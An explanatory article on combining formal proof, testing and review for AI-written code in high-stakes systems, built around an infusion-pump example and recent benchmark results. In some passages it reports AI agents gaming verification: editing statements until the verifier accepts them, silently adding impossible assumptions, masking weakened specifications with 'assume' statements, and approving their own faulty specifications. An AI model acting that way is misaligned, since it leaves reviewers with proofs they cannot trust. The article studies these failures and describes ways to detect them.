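# Formal verification, testing and human review as combined safeguards for AI-written software in high-stakes systems

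## AI-written code in high-stakes systems and the argument for several safeguards

Formal verification, testing and human review are the three main ways of finding mistakes in a program before it does harm. In formal verification, engineers prove, with a machine checking each step, that the program meets a precise statement of what it must do. Testing means running the program and looking at the results. In review, people read the program, or the evidence about it, and decide whether to accept it. All three were in use decades before AI could program. Coding agents, AI models that write, run and repair code over many steps with little human help, now produce a large part of new software, including some for aircraft, medical devices, cryptography and core infrastructure. One proposal for making such code safe is to use all three safeguards, so that a fault does harm only if the proof, the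 tests and the reviewers all miss it.

### What makes software high-stakes

Software is high-stakes when its failure can kill people or cause irreversible losses. Most software is not high-stakes. If a photo editor crashes, for example, the user can restart it.

Civil aviation sets stricter numerical limits on failures that could do more harm. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives makers of large airplanes guidance on how rare each kind of failure must be. A "major" failure condition, such as one that significantly increases the strain on the crew, may occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is once in 10 million flight hours for a "hazardous" condition, which may kill a few people, and once in a billion (10⁻⁹ per hour) for a "catastrophic" one, which causes multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane.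 In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition.

The limit applies separately to each catastrophic failure condition. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the aim is less than one accident per 10 million hours from all systems together. A typical large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause an accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, derive the same figure from the total operating life of all airplanes of a type, during which regulators expect no catastrophic failure. That life is between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each. A billion hours is around 115,000 years, so nobody can confirm such a rate by watching one machine run.

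A failure rate per hour suits parts that wear out, but software fails because of mistakes that are in every copy from the first day, whenever an input triggers them. For complex software-based systems, the FAA therefore considers how engineers developed and checked the system as well as calculated probabilities. In cryptography, attackers search for the triggering input, so its rarity in ordinary use doesn't make the system safe.

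### Faults, failures and the right specification

Suppose an infusion pump uses a motor to give a patient a drug. The pump's software counts the motor's pulses to track how much of the drug has been delivered, and the count resets to zero after 65,535.

That choice of number is a *fault*, a mistake in the program. It may have no effect for years. Once the count passes 65,535, the pump holds a wrong value, which Bloomfield and Rushby call an *error*. When the motor runs past the prescribed dose, the system has departed from the behavior that people specified or expected, which is a *failure*.

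A *specification* states what the program must do, for example "stop the motor once the delivered volume reaches the prescribed dose". Engineers can write it in English or, for a formal specification, in a logical language that a machine can process.

A *proof* is a chain of logical steps showing that the program meets its specification, and it covers every dose and pulse count that the specification covers. An engineer who tried to prove the pump program correct would get stuck at large pulse counts and so find the fault.

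A *test* runs the program once with a chosen input and checks the result. Tests at 5, 50 and 500 milliliters show only how the program behaves at those volumes. If none of them drives the count high enough, the tests will not reveal the fault.

*Review* relies on a person's judgment. A reviewer may or may not spot the undersized number. But a reviewer who knows hospitals can also raise a case that nobody wrote down, such as a nurse changing the syringe halfway through and the pump starting its count again from zero.

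If the specification doesn't cover syringe changes, a program can be proven to satisfy it and still give the patient nearly twice the dose. Engineers call checking that a program meets its specification *verification*, and checking that the specification describes the right program *validation*. Bloomfield and Rushby explain the difference by separating requirements, which concern the world (the patient gets no more than the prescribed dose), from specifications, which concern the machine (when the motor stops). They write that verification can in principle be perfect but validation cannot. They also consider the assumptions about the surrounding world to be often the hardest and most error-prone part of the whole job.

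### How much code AI writes

No one has measured AI's share of all new code (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026), but there are several partial counts. The broadest covers pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone must accept before they take effect. On GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, more than 40 percent of pull requests in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17 percent in March (Rojas, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, 2026, citing GitHub's *Octoverse*, 2026). These figures include only the agents that GitHub can detect, so the true share is higher. They also count every proposal equally, whether it changes one line or ten thousand.

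Academic counts are lower. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 1,152 code repositories and attributed to AI 16.8 percent of the pull requests submitted in the second quarter of 2026, up from 10.3 percent the quarter before, and 20.6 percent of the lines that projects accepted. The method does not detect code that a programmer copied from a chatbot or accepted from an assistant inside an editor. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) shows a similar rise, from 1.6 percent of individual code changes in December 2025 to 6.7 percent in March 2026.

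The share is far higher at the companies that build the models. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI wrote 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous fall, and that engineers approved it. Claude writes 80 percent of Anthropic's production code, according to *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026). All these figures cover software of every kind, so they give little idea of how much flight-control code comes from AI agents.

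### Defence in depth and the four premises

The idea of combining several safeguards has a military origin. A commander who defends in depth prepares several positions behind the front line, so that an attacker who breaks through one meets the next. Nuclear engineers adopted the term "defense in depth" for reactors. Ceramic pellets hold most of the radioactive material, metal tubes enclose the pellets, a steel vessel and its piping enclose the tubes, and a containment building encloses the vessel and piping. A release has to get past every barrier to harm the public.

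Bloomfield and Rushby recommend defence in depth for systems that have an AI model running inside them, such as self-driving cars. Nobody understands these models well enough to show that they are free of faults, they argue, so other components must guard against their failures. By contrast, a program written by an AI model is ordinary code. People can read it, tools can analyze it, and engineers can prove things about it just as if a person had written it, so the classical methods for avoiding faults remain available.

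The case for combining proof, testing and review on such code rests on four premises:

1. AI-written code contains faults too often for anyone to use it unchecked where the stakes are high.
2. Each safeguard, used alone, misses some faults that matter.
3. The safeguards miss largely different faults.
4. Projects can have the combination at a bearable cost.

The argument depends most on the third premise. If a fault that slips past the proof also tends to slip past the tests and the reviewers, the second and third safeguards add expense but little protection. The premises also contain no numbers. If all four are true, it follows that the combination is safer than any one safeguard and worth paying for, but not that its failure rate is as low as one in a billion hours.

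### How often AI-written code is faulty

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding recent test of the first premise. It starts from 150 real vulnerabilities, meaning faults that an attacker can exploit, in projects across seven programming languages. For each one, the researchers removed the code around the vulnerability and asked an agent to write it again at three scales (a single function, a whole file, and a larger part of the project), for a total of 450 tasks. The instructions described what the code should do without mentioning security. Hidden tests then checked separately whether the code worked and whether a known attack on it succeeded.

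Six leading agents wrote code that worked on 73.6 to 91.3 percent of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest share of tasks where the code both worked and withstood the attack, at 25.1 percent, and the other five scored between 16.4 and 24.7 percent. On 252 of the 450 tasks, none of the six produced code that was both working and secure, so choosing a better model would not have closed the gap.

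In one attempt, for example, the agent Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a component that imports archives of settings files. It wrote a 207-line program and its own checks, found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it failed all four security tests, because the file reader it chose creates whatever program objects an uploaded file names, and an attacker can choose the file. A user trying out the component would have seen nothing wrong. Two of the other agents used a restricted reader and passed every test.

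Agents succeeded most often on memory safety, in 34.3 percent of attempts. The defence there is a local check, such as checking that an index stays within its array. They almost never succeeded where the defence depends on a policy that the instructions left out. For example, they succeeded in 0.7 percent of attempts on tasks about which data to withhold from a reply. Wu and colleagues conclude that current agents write secure code as a by-product of writing good code, and do not anticipate attacks.

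Wu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult tasks, so these numbers are not a base rate for ordinary programming. They favored large projects and vulnerabilities that required extensive fixes, and every task involves code where a real project had already had a vulnerability. The results also depend heavily on the prompts, which did not mention security. When the team added one sentence asking for secure code, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 24.7 to 46.2 percent, and the share of its working solutions that were vulnerable fell from about 72 to about 47 percent. One of the four models that the team retested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, barely improved. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may do better.

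*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports similar results from a more controlled comparison, in which agents received the same task and only the security of the surrounding code varied. Insecure surrounding code led frontier agents to write similar vulnerabilities into the new code. Instructions could weaken or strengthen the effect but did not prevent it. When asked afterwards to review their work, the agents often recognized the vulnerabilities and traced them to patterns in the existing code. This matters for infrastructure, where new code usually joins a large body of old code. Agents are also unreliable at repairing vulnerabilities. *SecProbe* (2026) tested nine frontier models on finding and fixing them, and the best setup succeeded on 28.33 percent of tasks, though here too the method tends to select tasks that models find hard.

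Older figures look less severe, mostly because the tasks were smaller. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) recounts the best-known result, that about 40 percent of 1,689 programs from an early version of GitHub Copilot, a code-completion assistant, were vulnerable. In a later benchmark of complete web backends, attackers could exploit roughly half of those that worked. These figures are dated, and they don't show a trend because each comes from different tasks.

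Workplace data also cover faults other than security flaws. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the literature, cites monitoring data on 22,000 developers in which bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than output. Both results are what one would expect if agents' drafts regularly contain mistakes that somebody has to catch, but neither measures the fault rate of AI-written code, and teams may simply be attempting more.

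An obvious objection is that people write faulty code too. The 150 vulnerabilities in the benchmark of Wu and colleagues came from real projects, and human programmers presumably introduced most of them. Wu and colleagues compare agents only with one another, so their results cannot show that agents are worse than programmers. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) summarizes the best direct comparison, an experiment by Borg and colleagues with 151 professional developers. Some wrote code with an AI assistant and some without, and then different developers extended it without AI. The second group worked about as fast, and to about the same standard, whichever kind of code they had inherited. The experiment measured how easy the code was to maintain, not how secure it was, and it studied assistants working alongside a person rather than agents working alone.

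The objection rightly rules out one use of the evidence, which is to justify holding an agent's code to a stricter standard than a person's code for the same job. The first premise, however, is only that the code is too faulty to use *unchecked*. Human code is too faulty by that measure as well, which is why aircraft makers do not fly it unchecked. The premise would hold even if the flaw rate were far lower. If the benchmark overstated the problem a hundredfold, an agent would leave an exploitable flaw in well under 1 percent of comparable tasks, but a system assembled from five thousand such pieces would still contain around thirty exploitable flaws.

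The evidence is weaker in its subject matter, since nearly all of it concerns web services, software libraries and general business code. Flight software comes with far more detailed specifications than the prompts in these experiments, and agents may do better with those, or may fail in ways that no benchmark yet tests. For high-stakes code, the first premise is therefore an inference from other kinds of software. It is a fairly safe inference, because rejecting it would require positive evidence that agents' code is nearly free of faults, and no result so far comes close to providing that.

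## Formal specifications and how they go wrong

A proof is only as useful as the formal specification it is based on. Coding agents now often write the specification as well as the program and the proof. This is a problem because a specification that demands too little makes the program easier to write and easier to prove correct.

### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

Suppose the infusion pump has a function that computes the dose from the patient's weight in kilograms, the prescribed dose in milligrams per kilogram, and a maximum dose in milligrams. It must return the weight times the dose per kilogram, or the maximum if that is smaller. For a 20-kilogram child prescribed 2 milligrams per kilogram, with a maximum of 50 milligrams, the right answer is 40 milligrams.

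A *precondition* is what the function may assume about its inputs, for example that the weight is above zero and the other two numbers are not negative. The proof covers only inputs that meet the precondition. A *postcondition* is what the function must guarantee about its result. The two together are the function's *contract*. An engineer who worries about overdoses might write this postcondition:

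```
result ≤ maximum
```

The correct program satisfies it. So does a program that ignores its inputs and always returns 0, and a verifier, the tool that checks the proof, accepts both. Adding that the result must not exceed the weight times the dose doesn't help, since 0 passes that too. The exact postcondition has three parts:

```
result ≤ weight × dose_per_kg
result ≤ maximum
result = weight × dose_per_kg   or   result = maximum
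```

The first two lines keep the result from being too high, and the last keeps it from being too low. For any inputs, only one number satisfies all three lines, so every program that meets this specification returns the right dose.

An *invariant* is a condition that stays true the whole time a program runs. Once the pump has its dose, the motor delivers it in small pulses, and one invariant is that the amount delivered never exceeds the dose. To prove this, engineers show that it holds before the first pulse, when the pump has delivered nothing, and that each pulse keeps it true. The second step works only if the program checks before each pulse that a whole pulse won't exceed the dose. A pump that never starts its motor also satisfies this invariant, so engineers pair such *safety* properties (nothing bad ever happens) with *liveness* properties (something good eventually happens), in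 this case that the patient gets the drug.

Even the exact postcondition can't catch a data-entry mistake, because it relates the result only to the numbers the function receives. Suppose a doctor prescribes 2 micrograms per kilogram and a nurse types 2 into a field that the pump reads as milligrams. The function returns 40 milligrams, which satisfies the postcondition but is a thousand times the prescribed dose. The reverse mistake would give the child a thousandth of the dose, and the postcondition would still hold. Designers can add a plausible range for each drug and make the pump ask for confirmation outside it, but someone has to think of adding that check.

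### Four defects

Specifications fail in four different ways, and a proof goes through in all of them.

| Defect | Example in the pump function | A wrong program that passes |
|---|---|---|
| No postcondition | Nothing about the result | Any program that finishes without an illegal operation |
| A weak postcondition | The result is at most the maximum | One that always returns 0 |
| Impossible assumptions | The weight is at least 500 and at most 300 | Any program at all |
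| A faithful statement of the wrong wish | The exact postcondition, where the hospital needed a daily maximum | One that allows a full dose every hour |

A specification is *vacuous* if a wrong program can satisfy it because it is too weak or its assumptions can never hold. *Specification fidelity* is the broader matter of how well a specification captures what people want. The exact postcondition in the last row is not vacuous, since it allows only one answer for each input, but it has poor fidelity because it describes a different problem from the one people want solved.

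A function's preconditions can become impossible to satisfy when two people each add a sensible line. For example, one person has newborns in mind and writes a minimum weight in grams, and the other writes a maximum in kilograms. No weight satisfies both, so the proof has no cases to cover and succeeds immediately. If the code that calls the function is also verified, the mistake usually comes to light, because the verifier cannot prove that the weight meets the precondition. The mistake stays hidden when the call comes from unverified code, such as a touchscreen driver.

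Assumptions can also enter in the middle of a proof. Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, has an "assume" statement that makes it accept a claim without proof. In a case study of an agent verifying related Rust programs, *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) found that such statements and unproved lemmas masked weakened specifications. Verus still reported the lemmas as verified.

### How much "verified" can hide

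Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that the word "verified" mixes up three properties, which they call failure surfaces: the verifier accepts the program (Surface A), the program's postcondition refers to a separately written specification (Surface B), and that specification captures what the user asked for (Surface C). Most evaluations report only whether the verifier accepts the program.

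In one study, researchers rebuilt a published system in which an AI model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and a tool then translates them into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 ten times on each of the 164 short programming exercises in HumanEval. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the 1,640 programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7 percent had no postcondition, 3.4 percent had one that referred to nothing in the specification, and only 1.9 percent had one that referred to something in it. On two other sets of exercises, the share in this last group was 2.7 and 2.3 percent.

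Dafny still proved some properties of these programs, such as that they always finish. But the system expressed the intended behavior as worked examples, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. The proofs therefore gave no evidence that the programs behaved as intended, although most did, and 92.6 percent of all attempts passed HumanEval's basic tests. Vempaty and colleagues blame the metric for this, not the system, whose original prompt they had copied word for word.

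They also warn that a postcondition without a reference to a separate file is not necessarily vacuous. For example, "the result is 2 times the input" fully specifies a function that must double a number, but it fails their check because it names nothing in that file. A postcondition that names a condition from the file passes, even if that condition is always true. The 1.9 percent figure therefore measures whether programs follow a convention. The 94.7 percent figure is more worrying, because a program without a postcondition has no stated result to prove.

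The gap between B and C is smaller but harder to close. Vempaty and colleagues measured it on their own system, which rejects any component whose postcondition doesn't name part of the specification. On one set of Rust exercises, 124 of 1,080 fully verified attempts (11.5 percent) failed hidden tests. On a harder set, 229 of 1,545 (14.8 percent) failed. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests rather than from bad specifications. The other 1,316 attempts on the harder set passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them passed a stricter evaluation that included checks on the precondition and postcondition themselves. In many of the rest, the agent had apparently written a correct program with an inadequate specification.

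### How well AI models write specifications

Writing a specification is a different skill from writing the program. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) took 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and asked agents only for a precondition and a postcondition in Verus. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8 percent, followed by GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1 percent. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5 and 25.5 percent. Among 187 problems where GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification and each input had only one right answer, the same model could solve 153 in Python.

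The mistakes fall into three groups, illustrated here by a function that must return the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list, or −1 if the number isn't there.

- The specification may leave out an assumption about the input, such as that the list is sorted. This mostly costs effort, because the program must then also work on unsorted lists.
- It may reject correct outputs, for example by not allowing −1. A correct program then fails to verify, so somebody will notice.
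- It may accept wrong outputs, such as any position where the number occurs. This is the dangerous mistake, because a wrong program gets a valid proof and nobody has a reason to look again.

Completely vacuous contracts seem to be rare when a model has clear instructions to write a contract. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had AI models write contracts and proofs for existing Rust functions. Of the 7,081 results that Verus accepted, only 1.5 percent had a precondition that was provably impossible or a postcondition that was provably always true. Far more often, the contract included some requirements but not enough. In one task, the function had to return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The contract required the right length but not that the list come from the collection, so [9] would pass for a collection of [1, 2] and [3]. In total, 23.6 percent of the accepted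 contracts failed at least one concrete example.

Only 42.3 percent passed every check that Wang and colleagues applied, but the rest were not necessarily defective. The strictest check was an attempt to prove the contract equivalent to a reference contract, and more than half of the flagged contracts failed only that check. Such a failure can mean that the contract is wrong, that the prover wasn't strong enough, or that the reference is wrong. References are wrong often enough to matter. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious reference contracts, and review found likely defects in 36. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of a set of verified programming tasks in the language Lean, found errors in the specifications of 80 problems. In 48, the cause was a quirk of Lean, such as subtraction on natural numbers stopping at zero, so that 3 − 5 equals 0. In 21, the specification was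 based on a misreading of the task.

The models in these studies are no longer the best. The closest evidence on newer ones comes from mathematics. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean for 87.2 percent, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7 percent as faithful, and human reviewers confirmed most of the rejections. One rejected translation was the claim that any nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. This is false because Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every assumption but does not contain the identity.

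GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did much better. Without tools, they produced valid Lean for 94.3 and 96.0 percent of the statements, respectively. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, rejected 54 of these translations, but a closer review by two AI models classified only 4 of those as translation errors. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, and the textbooks may have been in the translating models' training data. The improvement is still large, and at least some of it probably carries over to software. It should help least when people ask for the wrong thing, because a hospital's idea of what a pump should do is usually less precise than a textbook theorem, which is already precise before translation.

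Zhang and colleagues also found a likely reason for unfaithful translations. When they let the GPT-5.2 agent see Lean's error messages and try again, the share of valid statements rose by 49 percentage points, but the share of faithful ones rose by only 27. An agent that keeps editing a statement until Lean accepts it will sometimes succeed by changing what the statement means. The same can happen when an agent writes a specification and a proof together.

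A related failure occurs when the requirement contains a mistake. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, took 12,784 correct steps from mathematical solutions and had an AI model make a false version of each. They then had eight AI systems translate both versions into Lean and used an automatic prover to check which translations were true. A faithful translation of a false step is also false, so if the prover could prove the translation, the translator had "silently corrected" the input. In one case, the false step concerned a real number x with 3ˣ = 5 and gave 51 where the right answer was 45. The translator declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumptions were impossible and the false claim became provable.

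All four systems trained specifically for translation did this often, and the one that handled correct steps best did it most. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it much less. No one has run this experiment on software requirements, where the behavior could do more damage. Requirements documents often contradict themselves, and an agent that fixes a contradiction without reporting it resolves a question that the customer should have answered.

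### Specifications that describe a different system

Contracts suit single functions. For a group of servers that must agree on a leader, engineers instead write a *system model*, usually in TLA+, which is a simplified description of the system's possible states and the steps between them. A tool then checks that the invariants hold in every reachable state. This method adds a source of error, because the model may not match the running system.

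*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI can write formal models of eleven real systems. The AI reads a system's source code and writes a TLA+ model. The benchmark then checks whether the model has valid syntax, runs, conforms to the real code, and satisfies a list of expected properties. To check conformance, the researchers record what the real system does and test whether the TLA+ model allows the same steps. AI models from 2025 did well on a simple lock of about 200 lines. On the code that keeps copies of the database Etcd in agreement, about 2,200 lines, the best conformance score was 15 percent.

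*Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, a SIGOPS article by the same team, reports that by 2026 the leading language models had near-perfect syntax but averaged about 46 percent on conformance and 41 percent on the expected properties. Their typical mistake was to reproduce a textbook design instead of modeling the actual code. When the team asked Claude for a TLA+ model of Etcd's code, for example, it returned something close to the published model of Raft, the general algorithm that Etcd uses.

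An AI-written model of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates other servers, contained both kinds of mismatch. In the real code, a server's new vote replaces its old one, but the model kept both and so could reach vote counts that never occur in reality. The real code also accepts messages from a later election round after updating its own round number, but the model ignored them. Extra states like the double votes mostly cause false alarms. Missing states are worse because checking the model can't reveal a bug in behavior it leaves out.

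Specula, an agent that the team built for this job, gets full scores on conformance and properties, so the weakness of the general models is not a fundamental barrier. But the conformance score covers only behavior that occurred in the recorded runs, and in one run, one of a lock's operations never occurred. And if the code is wrong, a perfectly conforming model is wrong in the same way. The model describes what the system does, so people still have to supply the properties that define what it should do.

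### Checking a specification

The simplest check for vacuity is to have the verifier try to prove that no input satisfies the precondition, and then that every possible output satisfies the postcondition. If either proof succeeds, the specification is worthless. This check takes little effort, but it finds only the extreme cases. A weak postcondition such as "the result is at most the maximum" would pass because it rules out some outputs.

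**Running the postcondition on good and bad outputs** finds more errors. A tool first turns the postcondition into a function that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. The engineer then collects examples of good and bad outputs. For the pump, with a weight of 20, a dose of 2 and a maximum of 50, 40 is a good output and 0 is a bad one. With a weight of 40 and the same dose and maximum, 50 is good and 80 is bad. The postcondition must accept every good output and reject every bad one, so "at most the maximum" fails because it accepts 0. The engineer tests preconditions the same way, using valid and invalid inputs.

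Bad examples, meaning invalid inputs and wrong outputs, exposed many faulty specifications that good examples missed. Agarwal and colleagues took many of their bad examples from Codeforces "hacks", inputs that contestants design to break each other's programs. GPT-5.3-Codex got 77 percent of its specifications right when they were judged only on valid inputs and correct outputs, but 58 percent when the bad examples were included. Running the examples was also more reliable than asking an AI to review the specifications. When GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed its own, it approved 49 of the 191 that the examples had shown to be wrong.

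Checking a contract against examples still misses some errors. Wang and colleagues made 943 small, known changes to good contracts, and their examples exposed 81.8 percent of them. The examples exposed nearly every precondition that had become too strict, but only 334 of 415 weakened postconditions, so they missed about one in five of the most dangerous changes. The deletion of one precondition, that a number N be above zero, went unnoticed because every invalid input in the set also broke some other rule. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend using invalid inputs that each violate a different rule, and wrong outputs that do the same.

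**Planting wrong programs** tests the specification together with the verifier. The engineer makes small changes to a correct program, such as returning the larger amount instead of the smaller, leaving out the maximum, or always returning 0. The verifier then tries to prove each version against the same specification. If a wrong version passes, the specification has a gap, and the planted mistake shows where. A failed proof is weaker evidence that the specification rules out the mistake, because the prover may have stopped before finding one. Some changes don't affect what the program does, and someone has to remove those. The AlphaVerus system makes the test adversarial by having a model try to write a trivial program that satisfies the specification.

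**Translating the specification back into plain language** requires no examples or programs. In *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), one AI model receives only the formal specification and describes in English what it guarantees. A second model compares that description with the original requirement. The first model must not see the requirement, because a model that has just read "sort a list" may describe sorting even if the specification doesn't guarantee it. The weak pump postcondition would be described as "returns an amount no greater than the maximum", which would make the missing weight easy to notice. In a real case, the requirement was to remove the first element of a list, but the model described a function that removes the last.

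Amster and colleagues tested back-translation on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements, some of them deliberately damaged. They damaged 182 Dafny pairs, changing the requirement in 62 and the contract in 120, and all 182 still passed verification. They scored each method by averaging its success rates on faithful and damaged pairs. On Dafny, back-translation scored 93.1 percent, against 84.0 percent for a single model that saw both texts and 88.9 percent for the same model with a checklist. Back-translation caught fewer damaged pairs when the first model could see the requirement. Its advantage also depends on which model is the judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91 and 95 percent across four formal languages in a single step, and the extra translation added almost nothing once it had the checklist. As models improve, the plain-language version may become more useful to human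 reviewers than to AI judges.

None of these techniques can detect a mistake in what people wanted the software to do. Each compares the specification with a written requirement or with examples that somebody chose. If nobody at the hospital thought of a maximum daily dose, the requirement doesn't mention one, and the examples don't include a patient who gets a full dose every hour.

### Specifying effects in the physical world

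People want a pump to help the patient recover, and researchers disagree about whether a formal specification can cover that outcome. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose that it can, using three parts: a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification if the model is right. For the pump, the model would describe how the drug's concentration in the blood responds to each dose, and the specification would set limits on that concentration. The model can cover a range of possibilities rather than being exact, and the guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm. The paper is about AI systems that act in the world, but the same approach would apply to a program that an AI wrote.

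Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that a proof is always about symbols and at best covers an approximation of the physical world. A strong guarantee would need a very precise model and very precise measurements of the starting conditions, and nobody has either for something as complex as the human body. He also doubts that AI will supply them soon enough to matter.

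Both sides accept that the proof applies only to the model. They disagree about whether models can be good enough where the stakes are highest, and the answer probably depends on the case. Engineers have long designed bridges and aircraft using approximate physical models and generous margins, so imprecision alone doesn't rule out the proposal. Margins help much less when nobody knows which effects the model omits, as with a new drug combination or a determined attacker, and Dickson's objection is hard to answer in those cases.

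The dispute doesn't arise for much high-stakes code, because its requirements concern only what the machine computes. An encryption function must compute certain bits from other bits, and a specification can state that completely. The pump's requirements are only partly of this kind. A proof can show that the function returns 40 milligrams for this child, but the evidence on whether 40 milligrams is a safe dose comes from clinical trials.

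## Machine-checked proof and how AI agents produce it

To show that a program meets its formal specification, a verifier first turns both into *proof obligations*, logical claims that contain no program steps. If every obligation is true, the program meets its specification for every input that the precondition allows.

Experts used to write most of these proofs by hand, and few projects could afford them. In CompCert, a C compiler that researchers proved correct, the proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). In 2026, AI agents wrote proofs millions of lines long in a few weeks.

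### From a program to a logical claim

The pump's dose function fits in five lines:

```
amount = weight × dose_per_kg
if amount ≤ maximum:
    result = amount
else:
    result = maximum
```

The program can take two paths, depending on whether the amount exceeds the maximum. For each path, the verifier assumes the condition that leads there, replaces "result" in the postcondition with the value that the path returns, and asks whether the postcondition follows. With *w* for the weight, *d* for the dose per kilogram and *m* for the maximum, the obligation for the first path is:

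```
If     w × d ≤ m
then   w × d ≤ w × d
and    w × d ≤ m
and    (w × d = w × d   or   w × d = m)
```

The first conclusion is true of any number. The second repeats the assumption, and the third holds because its left half does. On the other path the function returns the maximum, which gives:

```
If     w × d > m
then   m ≤ w × d
and    m ≤ m
and    (m = w × d   or   m = m)
```

Here the first conclusion follows from the assumption, and the other two are true of any number, which completes the proof. The proof covers infinitely many inputs in a few lines because *w*, *d* and *m* stand for any values. Neither obligation uses the precondition, so with ideal numbers the function would also meet its postcondition for a negative weight.

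Loops are harder to verify because the number of repetitions can vary, so the verifier can't list every path. Engineers supply an invariant, such as the pump's rule that the amount delivered never exceeds the dose. The verifier must prove that the invariant holds throughout the loop and that, together with the stopping condition, it implies the postcondition. Engineers also name a quantity that shrinks with every pulse, such as the amount still to deliver, so that the verifier can prove the loop ends.

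### An attempt that fails

The proof above assumes numbers can be arbitrarily large, but a pump's processor can only store them up to a limit. Suppose the programmers avoid fractions by storing the weight in grams, the dose in nanograms per gram, and the maximum in nanograms. Each is an unsigned 32-bit integer, which can hold values from 0 to 4,294,967,295. If a product is too large, it *wraps around*, meaning the processor keeps only the remainder after division by 4,294,967,296.

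Now a doctor prescribes 70 milligrams per kilogram for a 70-kilogram patient, with a maximum of 1 gram. In the pump's units, the weight is 70,000, the dose is 70,000 and the maximum is 1,000,000,000. The multiplication goes wrong:

```
70,000 × 70,000                 =  4,900,000,000
4,900,000,000 − 4,294,967,296   =    605,032,704
```

The wrapped number is below the maximum, so the function takes the first path and returns it. The patient gets about 605 milligrams instead of 1,000.

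An attempt to prove this version correct fails on the first path. The obligation now contains the wrapped product:

```
If     wrap(w × d) ≤ m
then   wrap(w × d) ≤ w × d
and    wrap(w × d) ≤ m
and    (wrap(w × d) = w × d   or   wrap(w × d) = m)
```

The first two conclusions still hold, since wrapping never makes a number larger. The third is false for this patient, because 605,032,704 is neither the true product nor the maximum. A specification with only upper limits on the dose would not have ruled out this mistake.

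The specification must also use unlimited integers where the program uses limited ones. If the multiplication in the postcondition wrapped around as well, both sides would equal 605,032,704 and the proof would succeed. Verus, the verifier for Rust, therefore uses unlimited integers in specifications and machine integers in programs. Someone translating a program into a proof language can make the opposite mistake of using unlimited integers where the program's integers wrap around. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had agents translate parts of the standard Python interpreter from C into Lean, where ordinary integers have no upper limit. The agent's translation of a C function that counts the numbers in a range uses addition and subtraction that wrap around at 2⁶⁴, as the C code does.

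The programmer can make the pump proof succeed in two ways. One is to do the multiplication in 64 bits, where the product of two 32-bit numbers always fits. The other is to leave the code alone and add a precondition that the weight is at most 60,000 grams and the dose at most 70,000 nanograms per gram. The product then never exceeds 4.2 billion, so it can't wrap around. The verifier accepts both versions, but the second proof doesn't cover a 70-kilogram patient, whose weight is above the precondition's limit.

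### Solvers and proof assistants

Verification tools fall into two families, which differ in who or what finds the proof. Dafny, Verus and SPARK, a verifiable version of the language Ada, pass the obligations to an automatic *solver*. The solver looks for a counterexample, meaning values that satisfy the assumptions but break the conclusion. For the second path of the ideal pump function, it can treat *w × d* as a single unknown number *p*. A counterexample to the first conclusion would need *p* to be both greater and less than *m*, which is impossible, so the conclusion is true for all inputs.

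A solver can also find a counterexample, such as the 70-kilogram patient, or stop without an answer. Solvers often stop this way on multiplication of unknowns, loops, and claims about every element of a list. The programmer must then add hints. Dafny lists the usual ones: intermediate claims for the solver to prove first, loop invariants, and shrinking quantities that show a loop ends. Most software developers have never learned the logic needed to write these hints.

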